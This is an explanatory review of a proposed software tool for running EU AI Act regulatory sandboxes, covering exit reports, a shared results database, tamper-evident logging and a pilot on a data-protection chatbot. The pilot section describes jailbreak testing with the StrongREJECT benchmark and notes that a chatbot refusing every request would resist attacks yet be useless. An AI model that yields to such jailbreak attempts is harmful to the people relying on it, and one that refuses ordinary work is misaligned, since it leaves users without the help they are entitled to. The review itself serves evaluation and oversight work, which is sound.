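In a sandbox, a company can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market, while a national authority supervises and advises. The company and the authority first agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, methods, timetable and safeguards. Taking part is voluntary, and small companies pay nothing except, in some cases, exceptional costs.

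ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces the main rules. The company stays liable for any damage its experiments do to other people. But if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the AI Act. They can suspend the tests if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk.

By 2 August 2027, each country needs at least one working sandbox, which it may share with other countries. The original deadline was a year earlier, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation* gives both the old and new wordings. The Commission's AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms.

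Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act. Regulators and notified bodies (the organisations that assess some products before sale) must take it "positively into account". But the report is not a certificate, and according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission's draft rules treat it only as evidence of participation and learning.

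### Why results must make sense abroad

The European Commission's *Article 58* requires participation in one country's sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If one company tests its CV-ranking software in Luxembourg and a competitor tests a similar product in Portugal, a notified body in Poland may have to take both exit reports into account. Both reports could describe the bias as "low" even though one is based on 200 CVs and the other on 20,000, so the assessors need to know how many CVs each test used.

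Countries will also differ in how thoroughly they can test. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may get more resources than others, and that companies might seek out a less strict sandbox. Comparable results would make a lenient sandbox easier to spot. However, Article 58 also protects national authorities' flexibility, so the EU can't simply prescribe one set of tests for all of them. A common format for results is an obvious compromise.

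Article 58(2)(i) requires sandboxes to help develop tools for testing and assessing AI. Buscemi and colleagues cite it as a further reason for comparable results, describing it as giving the AI Office the task of collecting combined findings from sandboxes, but the text doesn't contain that task. The closest duty is in Article 57, which requires national authorities to send the AI Office annual reports on matters such as incidents and lessons learnt. The authorities can write these reports in ordinary prose. The Commission may read an individual exit report only if the company agrees. The legal case for comparable results therefore rests mainly on mutual recognition, and neither article calls for a European database of test results.

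### From questionnaire to report

Suppose a company in Luxembourg wants to test software that uses a language model to rank CVs. This hypothetical case follows the Configurator's steps.

The company first answers a questionnaire about the system's risk category, its sector, its users, the other people it affects and the qualities to assess. A language model turns the answers into an AI System Card, a standard profile based on the idea of AI Cards. People can download it as a PDF, and programs can read a JSON version, which might look like this in simplified form:

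```json
{"system": "CV ranker 2.1",
 "risk_category": "high",
 "sector": "employment",
 "users": ["recruiters"],
 "affected": ["job applicants"],
 "qualities": ["fairness", "human oversight"]}
```

A technical tester then goes through an online catalogue with the company and chooses tests and controls. A control is a checklist item about how the company manages the system, for example whether somebody handles complaints. The tester can filter the catalogue by sector, type of system and quality. The catalogue has ten fully integrated tests so far. Five are for language models, including tests for bias and resistance to attacks, and the other five are for older kinds of machine learning.

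Next, the tester chooses which charts each role can open. The software distinguishes roles such as regulator, technical expert, lawyer, ethicist and business manager. For example, the company should not see the authority's internal deliberations, the authority may have no right to trade secrets about the model, and the tester may have no reason to read the legal risk assessment. The tester also assigns results to different versions of the report, such as a confidential one for the company, a dossier for the regulator and a public summary.

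The software now sets up a separate working environment for this assessment. It is designed to run on the company's own computers if necessary, so the CVs never have to leave them. An earlier proposal for such a tool, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), argues that getting equivalent results on any computer lets people in different countries understand each other's evaluations. That helps, but two countries running identical software can still choose different tests.

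One component connects to the model, runs the tests and saves the settings of each run. The results go into a shared database, and the specialists discuss them on a dashboard. The tester might comment that a gap between men and women is based on only 200 CVs, and the lawyer might reply that the company should look into it anyway. The company can then change the software and test it again.

Finally, a report generator inserts the results, charts and comments into templates and produces a PDF. Some sections are mandatory, so every group of readers gets a minimum of information. The authority can append the PDF to its exit report, which it still has to write itself.

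The team's requirements call for reports that both people and machines can read, but the report generator it describes produces only PDFs. The Polish assessors could load the system's profile and exported logs into a program, but to get the main findings they would have to read the PDF or ask for access to the database.

### A test result and a checklist answer in one form

The database follows an extended version of the Structured Metrics Metamodel, a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. A metamodel describes what kinds of information a record can contain and how they relate. This one separates a measure, which defines what to measure, from a measurement, which is one result of applying that definition. It also covers the thing measured and the circumstances, such as the date and the tool. The Luxembourg team added AI-specific information, including datasets,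 test settings and legal requirements.

Here are two invented records for the CV software, with simplified field names:

```yaml
- measure: Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's
  quality: fairness
  subject: CV ranker 2.1
  observation: {date: "2027-03-04", by: tester, tool: bias test 1.3}
  evidence: 200 test CVs
  value: 0.84

- measure: Staff check rejected CVs for bias every month
  quality: fairness
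  subject: CV ranker 2.1
  observation: {date: "2027-03-09", by: lawyer, tool: fairness checklist 1.0}
  evidence: six monthly reports
  value: "yes"
```

According to Buscemi and colleagues, this kind of model lets people compare, combine and report such results together. Reporting them together is easy because a program can retrieve everything about the fairness of CV ranker 2.1 in one search, and a reader can see that the company measured a gap and has staff looking for bias.

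Comparison is harder, because 0.84 is neither better nor worse than "yes". If the authority has set a criterion for each value, the program can check whether the value meets it. With a minimum ratio of 0.8, both records would count as met. The program can then list unmet criteria across tests and checklists, but a result of "met" hides that 0.84 is a fairly narrow pass. Combining the values directly would be worse, because counting "yes" as 1 and taking the average would give 0.92, which has no meaning.

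Countries most need to compare two results for the same measure. If Portugal records 0.91 for the competitor's product, a program can use the shared form to compare this with 0.84 and check whether the test versions match. The competitor's product may still look fairer only because the Portuguese testers used easier CVs. To prevent this, both sandboxes would have to use the same or similar CVs, which a database can't ensure.

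Anyone who contributes a test to the catalogue must state each metric's type, range, unit and, where relevant, formula, which should prevent some misunderstandings.

The team checked that results from all ten tests fit into the database without losing information. But all ten are technical tests, so the paper doesn't show that a completed checklist fits equally well, although this is one of the design's main attractions. The team acknowledges that nobody has tried the data model on specialised fields or new kinds of system.

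### How a hash tree reveals changes

An authority must be sure that nobody altered a result between the test and the report. The Configurator therefore writes its log to ImmuDB, an open-source database that lets people add records but not replace them. ImmuDB also keeps a hash tree, which condenses the whole log into one short code called the root.

Suppose the log of an attack test has four records:

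1. Test started
2. Settings: 100 attacks
3. Result: 31 attacks succeeded
4. Test finished

The database computes a hash of each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It then does the same with the two results. In this simplified version, a plus sign means joining two codes end to end:

```text
H1 = hash(record 1)        H3 = hash(record 3)
H2 = hash(record 2)        H4 = hash(record 4)

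H12 = hash(H1 + H2)        H34 = hash(H3 + H4)

root = hash(H12 + H34)
```

If someone later changes the 31 in record 3 to 3, H3 changes, which changes H34 and the root. H12 stays the same. An official who saved the original root can recalculate the root and see that the two don't match.

A single hash of the whole log would also reveal the change, but the tree lets the official check one record without seeing the others. To verify record 3, the official needs only that record, H4, H12 and the saved root. With about a million records, the official would need 20 hashes besides the root, instead of two. Checking records individually suits a sandbox, where the authority may be entitled to see a test result but not everything else in the company's log.

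The tree can't show that the original entry was correct. If the tester typed 3 instead of 31, the database would compute a valid root from the wrong number. The tree also doesn't include tests that nobody logged, so a company could still log only its best run, as with the OSCAL software.

The official also has to get the root early and keep it somewhere the company can't reach. If the company controls both the log and the only copy of the root, it can change a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. Buscemi and colleagues recognise that this protection depends on who keeps the root and on accurate clocks. So far, only the dashboard and the component that runs the tests write to this log.

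### A pilot with a data protection assistant

The team tried part of the software in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox trials before the 2027 deadline. The system tested was an Italian start-up's chatbot, which uses a language model to help organisations draft data protection impact assessments in English, French or Italian. EUSAIR acted as the public authority and provided legal experts. A tester from LIST worked with a product manager and a developer from the start-up.

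The team used two test modules. StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules, was already in the catalogue. The team wrote the other for this pilot, to measure how well the assistant completed assessments with different underlying models and in different languages.

StrongREJECT showed that the assistant was vulnerable to what the team calls a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks. The start-up then added guardrails, and the assistant resisted more attacks in the next run. The legal experts recorded their view of the remaining risk, and EUSAIR attached the assessment report to its official exit report.

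This is a good result for the start-up, which fixed a problem before selling its product. But the paper gives no figures for either run, so we can't tell if successful attacks fell from, say, 30% to 2% or from 30% to 25%. The developers also knew which benchmark they had to improve on, so a fresh set of attacks would test the guardrails better. A chatbot that refuses every request would resist all attacks but be useless, so a test should also check whether the guardrails interfere with normal work. The module for completing assessments could have shown this, but the paper doesn't report its results.

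A sandbox in another country can run StrongREJECT on its own chatbot and compare the scores, but it would have nothing to compare with the other module's results until somebody else used the same test.

The pilot covered the later stages of the process:

| Component | In the pilot |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire and system profile | Not used |
| Component that runs the tests | Not used (the team ran both tests separately and imported the results) |
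| Shared data model | Used without changes |
| Dashboard | Used without changes |
| Report generator | Used, with a template for each test |
| Tamper-evident log | Not used (the software produced no audit logs) |

The pilot shows that the database can accept results from outside tools and turn them into a report that a supervising body will use. This is useful because authorities will rarely get all their evidence from one program. But without a log, EUSAIR could not use the Configurator to confirm that nobody had changed the figures before the import.

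People also interpreted the results differently depending on whether they had technical, legal or other expertise. The team concludes that software can organise discussion of these differences but not settle them. An example of one such disagreement would have shown whether the comments on the dashboard preserved it.

### A profile written by a language model

The system profile comes from a single request to a language model, which can give different answers to the same input. In internal use, the model sometimes put a system in the wrong sector, left out groups it affects, or wrote much more about one system than about a similar one. Buscemi and colleagues have not measured how often these problems occur. People can correct the profile before anyone uses it, as the team did in internal exercises, but a busy user may skip this step.

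An omission from the profile can carry through to the final report. If the profile of the CV software doesn't mention applicants with disabilities, the tester is less likely to look for a test that covers them. Without that test, the report would contain no bad result for that group and no sign that anyone had forgotten it. The team also wants countries to use these profiles to find similar systems, so errors would undermine comparisons.

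The team plans to measure the consistency of the profiles and to replace the single request with an AI agent. The software would formally check the agent's output against the profile's schema. That check would catch a missing field but not a wrong value, such as "education" instead of "employment", because both are valid sectors. The questionnaire already asks about the sector and the people affected, so it might be simpler and work better to offer fixed options for those questions and copy the answers straight into the profile. The language model would then only have to write the description.

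### Who chooses the tests

The company helps choose the tests for its own product, so it may be able to avoid unfavourable ones. Suppose the CV software is fair to women but ranks older applicants too low. If the company persuades the tester to examine only gender, the report will be misleading even though every figure in it is true.

Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and offer two safeguards. The authority can require a minimum set of tests and controls, and the report lists everything the tester selected. They think this lets an authority see what is missing as easily as what is there. That seems too optimistic, because a list of completed tests doesn't include the ones somebody rejected, so an official has to know what else was available. This is manageable with ten tests but will be much harder with several hundred. The selection step also doesn't seem to be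 connected to the tamper-evident log yet.

The software could instead list every test in the catalogue that matches the system's profile and require a reason for each one left out:

```yaml
not_selected:
  - test: Age bias in CV ranking
    matches_profile: true
    requested_by: company
    reason: No data on applicants' ages
```

An official could then ask why the company doesn't collect the data, or have testers create CVs with different ages. This would work only if the profile is right and the catalogue contains the relevant test, so the authority should still set the minimum itself.

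The same people also decide which roles can see each result and where it appears in the report, so a company could agree to an age test and then try to keep the result out of the public summary. The mandatory sections limit this, provided the authority decides what they must contain.

The Luxembourg team currently vets all ten tests itself. It plans a "verified" category for outside tests that pass a published checklist, and a "community" category for tests that nobody has checked. A developer can declare that a test covers a particular article of the AI Act, but no authority is responsible for confirming such claims. Until one is, a company could cite an impressive-looking result under Article 15 from a test that measures little of what the article requires.

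### Eleven requirements and a self-assessment

The team derived 11 requirements for sandbox software from Articles 57 and 58, consultations with authorities and EU projects, and its own experience in the pilot. It then rated the Configurator and six alternatives against them. This table gives the Configurator's ratings:

| Requirement | Team's rating of its own software | Used in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
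| Choice of tests and settings for each case | Full | No |
| Compatibility with outside tests | Full | Partly |
| Dashboards for different specialists | Full | Partly |
| Open-source core | Full | No |
| Plug-ins from other developers | Full | No |
| Ability to run on the company's own computers | Full | No |
| Access according to role | Full | No |
| Automatic reports | Full | Partly |
| Tamper-evident log | Partial | No |
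| Shared data model and storage | Partial | Yes |
| Security | Partial | Not stated |

The three ratings are partial because these protections depend on whoever hosts the software as well as on the software itself. Some of the self-ratings look generous, although the team describes them as deliberately conservative. By the team's own definition, a feature that exists but has not been fully used in practice should get a partial rating. Role-based access and the ability to run on the company's own computers both got full ratings, even though the pilot used neither.

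The team was stricter with AI Verify, which it considers the alternative closest in purpose. It gave AI Verify no credit for compatibility with outside tests because the toolkit has no documented way to convert other tools' results into a common form. A partial rating would have been defensible, since AI Verify accepts plug-ins from outside developers. COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks that its developers linked to the AI Act's requirements for language models, also got no credit for compatibility.

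The team labels its own row as a self-assessment and explains the ratings. But it also wrote the requirements for sandboxes, while most of the alternatives have other purposes. HELM, for example, was not designed to hide a lawyer's comments from a company's engineers. An authority choosing software for 2027 would learn more from a trial in which its own staff took one system through the whole process, starting with the questionnaire, than from this comparison.
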